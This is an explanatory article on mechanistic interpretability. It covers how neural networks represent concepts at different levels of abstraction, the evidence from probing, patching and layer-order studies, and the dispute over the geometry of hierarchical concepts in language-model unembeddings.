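# Correspondences between levels of abstraction inside neural networks, and what interpretability research has found

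## What a correspondence between levels of abstraction would be

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the layout of those steps. A training process then sets the numbers inside them, often billions, by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody specifies what the network will learn. Interpretability is the field that tries to find this out, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain how the internal steps produce the output.

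Researchers have long suspected that networks hold simple and complex information, or specific and general information, in some kind of order. Part of the suspicion comes from work on vision. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places this result near the start of modern work on network internals. Later work on language models has claimed, for instance, that a general concept such as Asia has a regular relation to a specific one such as Tokyo. The phrase "correspondence between levels of abstraction" covers at least five different relations of this sort, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

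### Inside a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. A good continuation of "Tokyo is part of" is "Japan". Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia, so these places form a chain from specific to general. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested four models on such chains in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. In each pair of adjacent concepts in a chain, the more general one is the parent and the more specific one is the child.

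One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, from the company Meta. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of 4,096 numbers. The list passes through 32 layers, stages of computation that run one after another. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer for one input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Each layer adds to the list and leaves the old contents in the sum:

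h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention component adds, mostly by bringing in information from other tokens, and m(ℓ) is what its MLP component adds by transforming each token's list separately. So the activation for "Tokyo" at layer 20 is its starting list plus everything the first twenty layers added, and it can still contain information from layer 2 alongside information from layer 19. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary item as the next word by comparing the activation with a stored vector for that item, called its unembedding vector.

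According to the usual hypothesis, the information that Tokyo is in Japan lies along a direction φ in the space of those 4,096 numbers. The activations for Tokyo and Osaka would reach further along φ than the activation for Paris, as measured by the inner product of φ with each activation. An activation would then be approximately a weighted sum of such directions, so the one for Tokyo would contain some amount of "city", "in Japan", "capital", and so on. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong version covering all concepts and a weak version covering only some. They list many counterexamples to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

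A property that a network represents in this way is called a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of the term and provisionally settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a single neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers also use "feature" ambiguously, both for the thing inside the network that carries information and for what that information is about. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. In the example, the content is being in Japan and the vehicle is the direction φ. A claim about order among contents is therefore different from a claim about order among vehicles.

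A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that represents cities, athletes and insects presumably needs more features than that. A network can get around this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbors look faintly active too, but this does little harm when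 features seldom occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large space can hold far more features than it has dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Its best-known symptom is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If superposition occurs, it complicates claims about levels. An overlap between the directions for Japan and Asia might reflect that Japan is in Asia, or it might be a by-product of fitting more features into a space than it has dimensions.

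Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used tool for undoing the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation h as a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z:

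‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D rebuilds the activation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each entry in z, together with the direction that D assigns to it, is a latent. If a latent is active on Tokyo, Osaka and sentences about the yen, a researcher may label it "Japan", but that label is a guess. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish "latent" from "feature" partly because "feature" already has several meanings, and a latent may not match anything the network uses.

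### Reading a property out, and showing that the network uses it

The simplest way to look for a known property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. One could collect activations for several thousand cities and train a probe to name the country. Suppose it scores 87.8%, a figure that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses to ask what such a score means. By itself, the score means little. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 4,097 points in general position into any two groups, so a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network.

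Probing therefore needs controls, which are comparison cases where the property should be absent. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, gave words random labels, trained the same probe again, and called the difference between the two scores selectivity. In the city example, this would mean assigning each city to a random country. If the probe does nearly as well with these labels, it has memorized cities. Other researchers train the probe on a network with random parameters, and Belinkov notes that a probe can recover a good deal even from such a network's activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing this literature, describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property where someone looked.

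Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with synthetic tasks in which a property of the sentences varied at random and was irrelevant to what the network had to learn. Probes still recovered the property well above chance.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. Sakata and colleagues used the same directions for a reading test and an intervention, which makes the two easy to compare. They fitted a linear map from a child concept's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer, then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa,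 so the maps could not succeed by memorizing the test cities. The reading test matched each child to the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activation. In the intervention, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" at every layer, and added the direction for Germany. They counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

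For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores are nearly equal, at 68% for reading and 67% for intervention. For animals and plants in Qwen3 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, the reading test finds the right parent in 80% of cases, but the intervention works in only 12%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. Alternatively, the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

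Interventions also need to be compared with simpler baselines. When Sakata and colleagues replaced their directions with a cruder one, the plain average of the activations of a parent's known children, the edit still succeeded for 42% of places. A successful edit shows that a direction affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out other ways the network could represent the same thing. Barez and colleagues make this point about a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, since undiscovered structures may have the same effect.

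### Five relations under one name

Depending on the claim, "level" can mean a position in the network (layer 3, layer 30), a rank in a classification (Tokyo, Japan, Asia), or a degree of detail in a description (an algorithm in words, or the numbers that implement it). "Abstract" is almost as ambiguous, since it can mean complex (having many parts) or general (covering many cases). A feature for "a sentence in which the governor of Tokyo resigns" is complex but quite specific, while one for "Asia" is general but simple.

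The claim that comes from research on image networks is that **later layers build complex features from simpler ones**. An early layer would register the token "Tokyo", a middle layer would recognize a city, and a later layer would combine the city with the words after it to represent a question about what the city belongs to. A network could do this without having any general concepts. For example, it could assemble "Tokyo is part of Japan" and "Osaka is part of Japan" as two separate memorized phrases. There would then be no feature for Japan that both cities share, no particular relation in the network between Japan and Asia, and no internal step that looks up a country. The network might also handle people and animals quite differently.

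A second claim is that **general and specific concepts are arranged in an orderly way**. For instance, the step from a parent concept to its child might always be at right angles to the parent's direction. Sakata and colleagues cite a finding roughly of this type by Park and colleagues, who studied unembedding vectors. Such order could exist only among the stored vectors for the words "Tokyo", "Japan" and "Asia". The layers would then play no part in building it, the activations for Tokyo and Osaka would not need to have anything in common, and the model might still answer questions about both cities by rote. The names of athletes might show no such order.

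Some claims say that **the same pattern recurs in different domains or at different scales**. The relation of Tokyo to Japan might look like that of a baseball player to baseball players in general, or like that of Japan to Eastern Asia, one level up. But a recurring pattern need not have anything to do with abstraction. Suppose that, from the first layer on, the network orders cities along a line by how often their names occur in its training text, and does the same for countries, athletes and insects. This pattern recurs across domains and scales, but Tokyo's position on its line carries no information about Japan.

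Whether **one abstract feature serves many concrete cases** is a separate question. If one does, a single direction for "in Japan" would play the same role for Tokyo, Osaka and a small town that appears twice in the training text. Another direction, "in Asia", could do the same for Tokyo, Osaka and Beijing. Both directions could be present from the start and at any angle to each other, and the network could have nothing similar for athletes. It could also answer "Asia" directly from the "in Asia" direction, without using Japan or Eastern Asia as intermediate steps, in which case it would be false to say that the network moves up one level at a time.

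That description belongs to the last kind of claim, that **a high-level algorithm maps onto the low-level computation**. For example, the algorithm might find the country a city is in, then the country's region, then the region's continent. The claim is that particular activations correspond to each of these three variables. One could test it by replacing the activations that stand for the country in a run on Cairo with those from a run on Tokyo, which should change the answer from Africa to Asia. Williams and colleagues present causal abstraction, the formal version of this idea, as a way to relate high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network when each serves a different purpose.

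An algorithm can map onto a network whose internal representations are otherwise disorganized. For example, the network could represent Japan with one arbitrary pattern of numbers when the city is Tokyo and another when it is Osaka, as long as the mapping counts both patterns as "Japan" and later steps treat both correctly. The two cities would then share no single feature for Japan. The patterns for regions and continents could be just as arbitrary. They need not have any order, resemble the patterns for athletes, or become more complex with each lookup, which only replaces one code with another.

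Real networks may well show several of these relations together, and one can produce another. For example, if the activation for Tokyo contains the direction for Japan, and the direction for Japan contains the one for Asia, then sharing produces a kind of arrangement. Researchers still have to measure each relation separately.

### What to ask of each finding

**Is the structure stronger than in a control?** Controls are needed for more than probes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between them is usually around 1/64. Finding that parent and child concepts are perpendicular is therefore weak evidence of structure until someone repeats the measurement with the parents shuffled, so that Tokyo falls under Brazil. Other findings need a comparison with a network that has random parameters, to show how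 much of a pattern comes from the architecture or the input text rather than from learning.

A pattern in activations may be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To test this, researchers change the activation and compare the result with a prediction made beforehand, then do the same with a rival direction, as in the comparison of 67% with 42% above. To show that the network's activations map onto an algorithm, the answer must change to the particular value that the algorithm gives.

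Whether a correspondence recurs in other networks is a separate question from whether it recurs across domains within one network. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the claim that networks converge, often called universality. In the weak version, independently trained networks arrive at similar algorithms or computational patterns, though they may encode them differently. For example, two models might both get from Tokyo to Asia by way of Japan. In the strong version, the internal representations also approach a common form, so the layout of cities and countries in one model would resemble the layout in the other. Barez and colleagues find the weak version better supported, and they report that the similarity measures behind the strong version have proved fragile. Networks that agree may have learned from much the same text, which may explain the agreement better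 than anything general about how networks handle abstraction.

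## Whether later layers represent more abstract things

The convolutional networks used for images in the 2010s consist of layers of units, and each unit scans the whole image for one pattern. Zeiler and Fergus trained such a network on 1.3 million labeled photographs and collected, for a sample of units, the nine images that activated each one most. They then ran the activations backwards through the network to find the pixels responsible. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colors, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in various poses.

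### How an image network assembles a car

Pictures of this kind show what excites a unit, but they leave open how the network computes the response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the answer in the weights of InceptionV1, an image network from Google. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Leaving some details aside, the activation of a unit at position p in the image is:

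x(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(j, d) · x(j, p + d))

The sum runs over every unit j in the previous layer and every small shift d from p, and b is a constant. If unit j responds to wheels, a positive weight for a downward shift means that a wheel below the center raises the activation, and a negative weight means that a wheel there lowers it.

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars. Much of its input comes from three units in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive in the upper part of the convolution kernel and negative in the lower part. The weights from the wheel unit have the reverse pattern, and those from the car body unit are positive, especially in the lower part. The three contributions add up and activate the car unit when an image has windows above wheels, but they partly cancel when the wheels are on top.

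Olah and colleagues found a similar pattern of weights in lower layers. A unit that detects curves of one orientation has positive weights from cruder detectors of similar curves, positioned along the arc, and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the opposite way.

These circuits are good evidence that some complex features are combinations of simpler ones, because the combination is directly visible in the weights. But they are a small, hand-picked sample from one network, and labels such as "wheel" rest on human judgment. Even in the car example, the concepts become less clean in the next layer, where the network spreads its information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition.

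### Texture instead of shape

A network can contain detectors for wheels and windows and still classify most images by something simpler, like texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. None of the four networks they compared with people reached 50%.

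Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training images in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of cases. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that more shape information could be decoded from the later layers than the networks' answers reflected. The edges-to-objects story was therefore a fair description of what many units respond to but a poor description of what the answers depended on.

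Later image models narrowed the gap. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their model chose the shape in 87% of cases. The model is a transformer, the architecture that language models use, and it was much larger than ResNet-50 and trained on far more images, so we can't tell from the score alone which of these differences mattered. The score also describes the whole network's behavior, so it doesn't show which layers represent shape.

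### Grammar before meaning in BERT

For language, the best-known evidence of an ordering concerns BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with the stages of older language software, which labeled parts of speech, then analyzed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom.

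Their method, edge probing, trains a small classifier to label a few words from their activations. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", for example, the classifier might receive only the activations for "Toronto" and have to predict what type of thing the word refers to. It can use the rest of the sentence only if BERT has already moved information from there into those activations. The eight tasks included parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's own parameters fixed so that training the classifiers could not change its representations.

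They located each task in two ways. In one, the classifier receives a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights s(ℓ), which add up to 1. The average layer under these weights, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), is the task's center of gravity. In the other, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) that each layer brought. From this they computed an expected layer:

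expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose the score is 80% with only the word vectors that enter the network, rises to 90% once layer 1 is available and 92% once layer 3 is, and then stays there. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 12, or about 1.3.

On both measures, Tenney and colleagues found the same progression in the 24-layer version of BERT, from parts of speech through phrases, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. The 12-layer version had roughly the same order, scaled to its depth. They also found that grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them.

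The order held on average, but individual sentences often departed from it. For "Toronto" in the sentence above, the classifiers initially gave the type as a place. Using later layers, they identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked" and then changed its type to an organization, the sports team. Here a judgment about meaning led to the correction of a more basic one.

### The dispute over the layer order

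Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. Some tasks require information from words that are far apart. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, these tasks may appear in later layers for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers grouped the examples by context length, the number of words the label depends on, and calculated the expected layer for each length.

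At every context length, identifying dependencies had a lower expected layer than identifying named entities. But if the dependency examples are all nine or more words long and the named entity examples are three to five, the order appears to reverse. By varying the mix of lengths for all seven tasks in their study, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings. Some pairs of tasks kept their order whatever the mix, so length doesn't explain every difference between layers. Still, a ranking from one dataset can't establish a sequence of processing.

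In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated how closely two measures, the expected layer and the center of gravity, followed the supposed order of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the center of gravity, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight tasks.

The strong correlation has another explanation. For every task, the largest improvement came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first. On tasks that involve meaning, unlike the others, small improvements continue through the rest of the network. If a task improved equally at all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. A high expected layer can therefore mean that the information is spread across layers, not that it appears late. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit equally well with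 a network in which surface form, grammar and meaning develop side by side.

They reached a similar result for a study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed surface information in BERT's early layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the late layers. Across the study's ten tasks, the rank correlation between each task's best layer and its supposed level was 0.596. Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and the presence of particular words, it fell to 0.269. The results still support the claim that such surface properties are easiest to read from early layers, but the evidence that grammar comes before meaning is much weaker.

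### Objects, relations and analogies in larger models

BERT is small by later standards, and it processes a sentence in both directions, while current language models process text from left to right. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tested two left-to-right models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B with 28 layers and Llama-3.3-70B with 80. The texts were very short, which kept the property under study simple and easy to vary. At each layer, Bogdan trained classifiers or regressions to predict the property from the activations, and treated the layer with the best predictions as representing it most strongly.

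For single objects, the texts had the form "An apple", and the classifiers predicted 20 properties of 300 objects, such as whether each was edible. In the smaller model, accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7 for these properties and in layers 8 to 12 for relations between two things. One experiment on relations used human ratings of how likely an object was to appear in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. In another, the classifier predicted whether an animal would eat a food, as in "A leaf and a deer". Bogdan trained this classifier on plant-eaters and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by remembering particular animals.

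Analogies between four things peaked slightly later, in layers 10 to 15. The hardest version compared "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" with the same sentence after "egg" and "chicken" were swapped. Each half of the swapped sentence still contains two related things, so the classifier can detect the swap only if the activations reflect a comparison of the halves.

This pattern could reflect increasing abstraction, from objects to relations to relations between relations. But the number of words involved also rises, from one to two to four, so the objection of Slobodkin and colleagues applies here as well. Another of Bogdan's experiments suggests that the distance information has to travel matters on its own. Bogdan added about a hundred words of identical filler after each text and read the activations at the last filler word. The classifiers could still detect, for example,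 whether the two objects at the start were related, but they now did best at deeper layers, even though the property was no more abstract than before and the model only had to carry it further.

In the 80-layer model, abstraction didn't increase steadily with depth. Relations and analogies were easiest to decode in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33, and harder to decode in between. This double peak appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies, most clearly in the outputs of the attention and MLP components. The dip doesn't mean that the model lost the information, because each layer adds to a running sum. The components between the peaks were adding less of it in a form that a simple classifier could read.

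Bogdan noticed that decoding from the filler texts improved during the dip. Bogdan speculates that the model may first work out the local phrase and then start a second hierarchy for the wider text, or may use information about the wider text to revise what it had computed about the phrase. The same double peak appears in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Size alone therefore can't explain the double peak. Unlike its smaller relative, Llama-3.3-70B had additional training to follow instructions, which could also matter.

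### Moving a concept from one run to another

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) used an intervention instead of classifiers in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*. They looked at generality, whereas Bogdan had looked at complexity, and compared specific concepts with their parent concepts, such as soda with beverage.

Their technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The model first reads a sentence such as "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the researchers save the activation for "turmeric" at one layer. The model then reads "The color of a cherry is". In a further run on the same sentence, they replace the activation for "cherry" at that layer with the saved one for "turmeric". If the patch carries over what the model knows about turmeric, "yellow" should become more likely. The effect at layer ℓ is the change in the score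 of that answer:

Δ(ℓ) = z(yellow, patched at layer ℓ) − z(yellow, unpatched)

For each noun, Almeida and colleagues calculated the weighted average position of the five layers with the largest effects. They then averaged these positions across all the nouns in each concept. Their data had 892 sentences and 241 concepts covering animals, foods and trees, and they tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

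On average, the specific concept came at an earlier layer than its parent in about 61% to 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the order were random. Six of the 18 combinations of model and category fell outside that range. For trees, the figure was 89% in Gemma-2-9B and 22% in Llama-2-7B, so the two models had nearly opposite orders. For animals in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it was 50%. Almeida and colleagues found no consistent order across models when they patched individual attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention component) instead of whole layers.

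The statistics may also make the pattern look stronger than it is. The tree category has only 45 pairs, from six parent concepts with an average of 7.5 children each. All the children of one parent are compared with the same parent value, so a single parent at an unusually late layer can turn several pairs into successes. When that happens, the study's binomial test will overstate the evidence because it treats the pairs as independent. Word frequency is another possible influence, and Almeida and colleagues found a weak association with it in half of the cases they could check.

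More importantly, the intervention doesn't directly test when the model represents a general concept. The position of "beverage" is the average position of the nouns listed under it, and the prompts ask about properties such as color. No prompt asks whether soda is a beverage. Replacing a noun's activation at an early layer is also almost the same as replacing the word, so a large effect there shows that the noun's properties can still reach the answer from that point, but not that the model stores the concept in that layer. The study therefore gives moderate evidence of a difference between nouns at different ranks, and much weaker evidence that a model moves from specific to general as it processes a word.

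### Where speech models put their phonemes

Models that learn from recorded speech offer a different test, since they start with raw sound and have to find even the basic units of language for themselves. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied one type of probe to three kinds of structure. Linguists can express each as distances. Two vowels are close if the mouth forms them in similar ways, two nouns are close if few steps separate them in WordNet (a database of concepts arranged from general to specific), and two words in a sentence are close if few grammatical links separate them. The probe looks for a linear map B that makes distances between activations match these distances d:

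‖(h(i) − h(j))B‖² ≈ d(i, j)

The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances on examples the probe hasn't seen.

In Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, the distances between vowels were clearest between 50% and 80% of the way through the network, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.2 in an untrained copy, and copies trained on music or environmental sounds also did poorly. Phonemes are usually considered the lowest level of linguistic structure, yet in the 12-layer version of the model they were clearest at layer 9. A text model receives tokens as input, so it doesn't have to build them from sound. Which features count as early or late therefore depends on what the input already supplies, and layers with the same number in two models may have little in common.

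The controls changed the results for the other two structures, the noun hierarchy and grammar. Speech models scored at most about 0.1 on the noun hierarchy, and so did models trained on music or French. Most of that score probably came from sound alone, since "dog" and "hunting dog" share a word and are also close in WordNet. On grammar, Wav2Vec 2.0 reached 0.76, nearly the 0.81 of a text model with 1.4 billion parameters. But a crude tree that links each word to its neighbors already matches much of the correct grammatical tree, and only the models trained on English fitted the correct tree better than the crude one.

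Orhan and colleagues propose that phonemes emerge before grammar during training, which is not an order across layers. Khorrami and Räsänen trained other kinds of network on speech and, according to *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), found a clearer order by depth, with phonemes most prominent in early layers, syllables in the middle and words in deeper layers. This order makes sense because a network that recognizes words by their sounds has to process the sounds first. However, it is an order of size and complexity, and a word is not a more general concept than a syllable.

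### How far depth tracks abstraction

A feature computed from other features has to come after them. That is enough to explain why wheel features come before car features in InceptionV1, and why object features come before analogy features in a small language model. But this constraint applies only within a single chain of computation. It still allows a network to finish one chain in layer 5 and start another in layer 30, as the double peak may indicate, or to use a judgment about meaning to determine a word's type.

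The last layers of a language model are another exception, because they have to produce a particular next word. In Bogdan's smaller model, the properties of single objects were easiest to read in the early layers, then became harder to read, and became easier again in the final layers. In every model Orhan and colleagues tested, the match with WordNet was best at intermediate depths and declined towards the end. The most abstract part of a language model, if there is one, is therefore more likely to be in the middle than at the end.

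Depth is a reasonable guide to how much context and how many steps a feature requires, at least in the first half of a small model, but a poor guide to how general the feature is. The patching study is the only one here that directly compared general and specific concepts, and its results varied with the model and the category. All of these language models also date from 2024 or earlier. Finding a feature in layer 40 is therefore little reason to call it more abstract than one in layer 10. Determining how a general concept relates to its specific cases requires examining the representations of the concepts themselves.

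## How general and specific concepts are arranged in language models

A language model has an unembedding vector for each item in its vocabulary, including "owl", "bird" and "animal", so a researcher can compare these concepts without running any text through the model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the vector for a general concept is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a more specific concept. Going from "animal" to "bird" therefore changes the vector without changing its component in the "animal" direction.

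Other researchers soon found the same right angles using categories they had made up. The dispute that followed helps separate what in the finding depends on the meanings of words from what any list of words would produce.

### Why a concept has a length

The last step of a language model turns the final activation λ(x), for a text x, into a probability for each vocabulary item y with unembedding vector γ(y):

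P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the inner products between the activation and the unembedding vectors, normalized over the whole vocabulary. Stretching the unembedding vectors in some direction and shrinking the activations to match would leave every prediction the same but change the angle between the vectors for "owl" and "bird". An angle therefore means little until someone has chosen the coordinates in which to measure it.

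Park and colleagues wanted coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently come out perpendicular. An example is the sex of the person a word refers to and the language the word belongs to. They approximated such coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

E[γ] is the average vector over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors spread around it. After this step, the vectors spread equally in all directions.

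Next came a definition of what it takes for a vector ℓ to represent "animal". Adding ℓ to the final activation must make animal words more likely, and it must not change anything else, including the odds of a mammal against a bird. Otherwise ℓ would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal". Adding ℓ changes the log-odds of a word y₁ against a word y₀ by

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

For "cat" and "dog" this change has to be zero, so both words must have the same inner product with ℓ. In this sense, they count equally as animals. By the same reasoning, all non-animals have the same inner product with ℓ, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero.

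This also determines the length of a concept's vector. If a direction of length 1 represents "animal" and its inner product with every animal word is b, then the vector ℓ_animal is that direction scaled to length b. Its inner product with any animal word is b², which is also its squared length, and its inner product with any other word is 0. The length matters because the difference between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

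Now subtract ℓ_animal from ℓ_bird. The difference has one inner product with all birds, another with all other animals, and 0 with everything else, so it represents the contrast between birds and other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not affect that contrast, because it is a distinction within the animals. It follows that the two vectors are perpendicular:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "owl" is the sum of the vector for "animal", the step from "animal" to "bird", and the step from "bird" to "owl", all at right angles to one another. The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" should point in somewhat similar directions because both contain the "animal" vector. The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" form the corners of a triangle, and the "animal" vector is perpendicular to each of its sides.

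The proof assumes that vectors with these properties exist. Park and colleagues didn't expect training to produce them exactly, and they didn't try to explain why a model would have them at all. They treated both as questions to answer by experiment.

### The test on WordNet

Their main test used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with about 256,000 vocabulary items and 2,048 dimensions. For each concept in WordNet, they listed the vocabulary words that fall under it, including plurals, verb forms and capitalized versions. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words.

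To estimate a concept's vector, they looked for a direction along which its words lie far from the origin and close to one another. If g_w stands for the whitened vector of a random word from the concept w, that direction is proportional to

Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w)

The length is the average projection of the concept's words onto this direction. Most concepts have far fewer words than the model has dimensions, so the covariance matrix needs statistical smoothing before it can be inverted.

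In the first experiment, Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts that a word's projection, divided by the vector's squared length, will be 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words came out near 1 and random words near 0. When, as a control, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the vectors among the words, so that "owl" might receive the vector for "invoice", the held-out words came out near 0. Only the held-out words are informative, because the method sets each concept vector's length so that the training words average exactly 1 with or without shuffling.

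In another experiment, researchers added the step from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile against a mammal fell by only 0.06 on average. Steps from "fluid" to "solid" and from "scientist" to "contestant" also had large effects on their own categories and small average effects on their subcategories. But individual word pairs varied. For reptiles and mammals, the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for a particular pair could easily change by a factor of three in either direction.

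This experiment checks the geometry a second time but doesn't test whether the model's computation relies on a concept of "animal". The change in log-odds is the same for every text, so one can calculate it from the stored vectors without running the model. The vectors for this experiment also came from all the words in each category, including the words whose odds were then measured.

Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from the parent to its child. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, meaning the two were nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts. They found much the same for verbs and for the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Without whitening, the two were no longer at right angles.

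### Made-up categories with the same right angles

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same method to categories that should not have this structure. One set had five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. Another was made up of emotions, including joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Both sets gave plots much like the ones for animals. Animal words also gave similar plots when the researchers assigned them the random vectors of an untrained model.

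Their simplest example shows why. A model has only six vocabulary items, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. They label a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These words are meaningless, and nothing in the model corresponds to them.

By the rule for lengths above, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3, and the vector for "lant" is a. Their inner product is

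(a + b + c)/3 · a = 1/3

The inner product of the "blegg" vector with itself is 3 × 1/9, which is also 1/3. Subtracting one from the other gives

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The parent vector is perpendicular to the step from parent to child when the parent has the right length. Golechha and colleagues wrote the parent as the plain sum a + b + c, which makes the dot product 1 − 3 = −2 and the cosine about −0.82, so the two are not perpendicular. Their conclusion holds once the length is corrected. The step from "lant" to "nant" is perpendicular to "blegg" with either version.

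This holds for numbers other than six. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has an inner product of 1/n with each of them, and therefore also with the average of any subset and with itself. So if the words in a list have such vectors, the list's average is perpendicular to the difference between that average and the average of any shorter list drawn from it.

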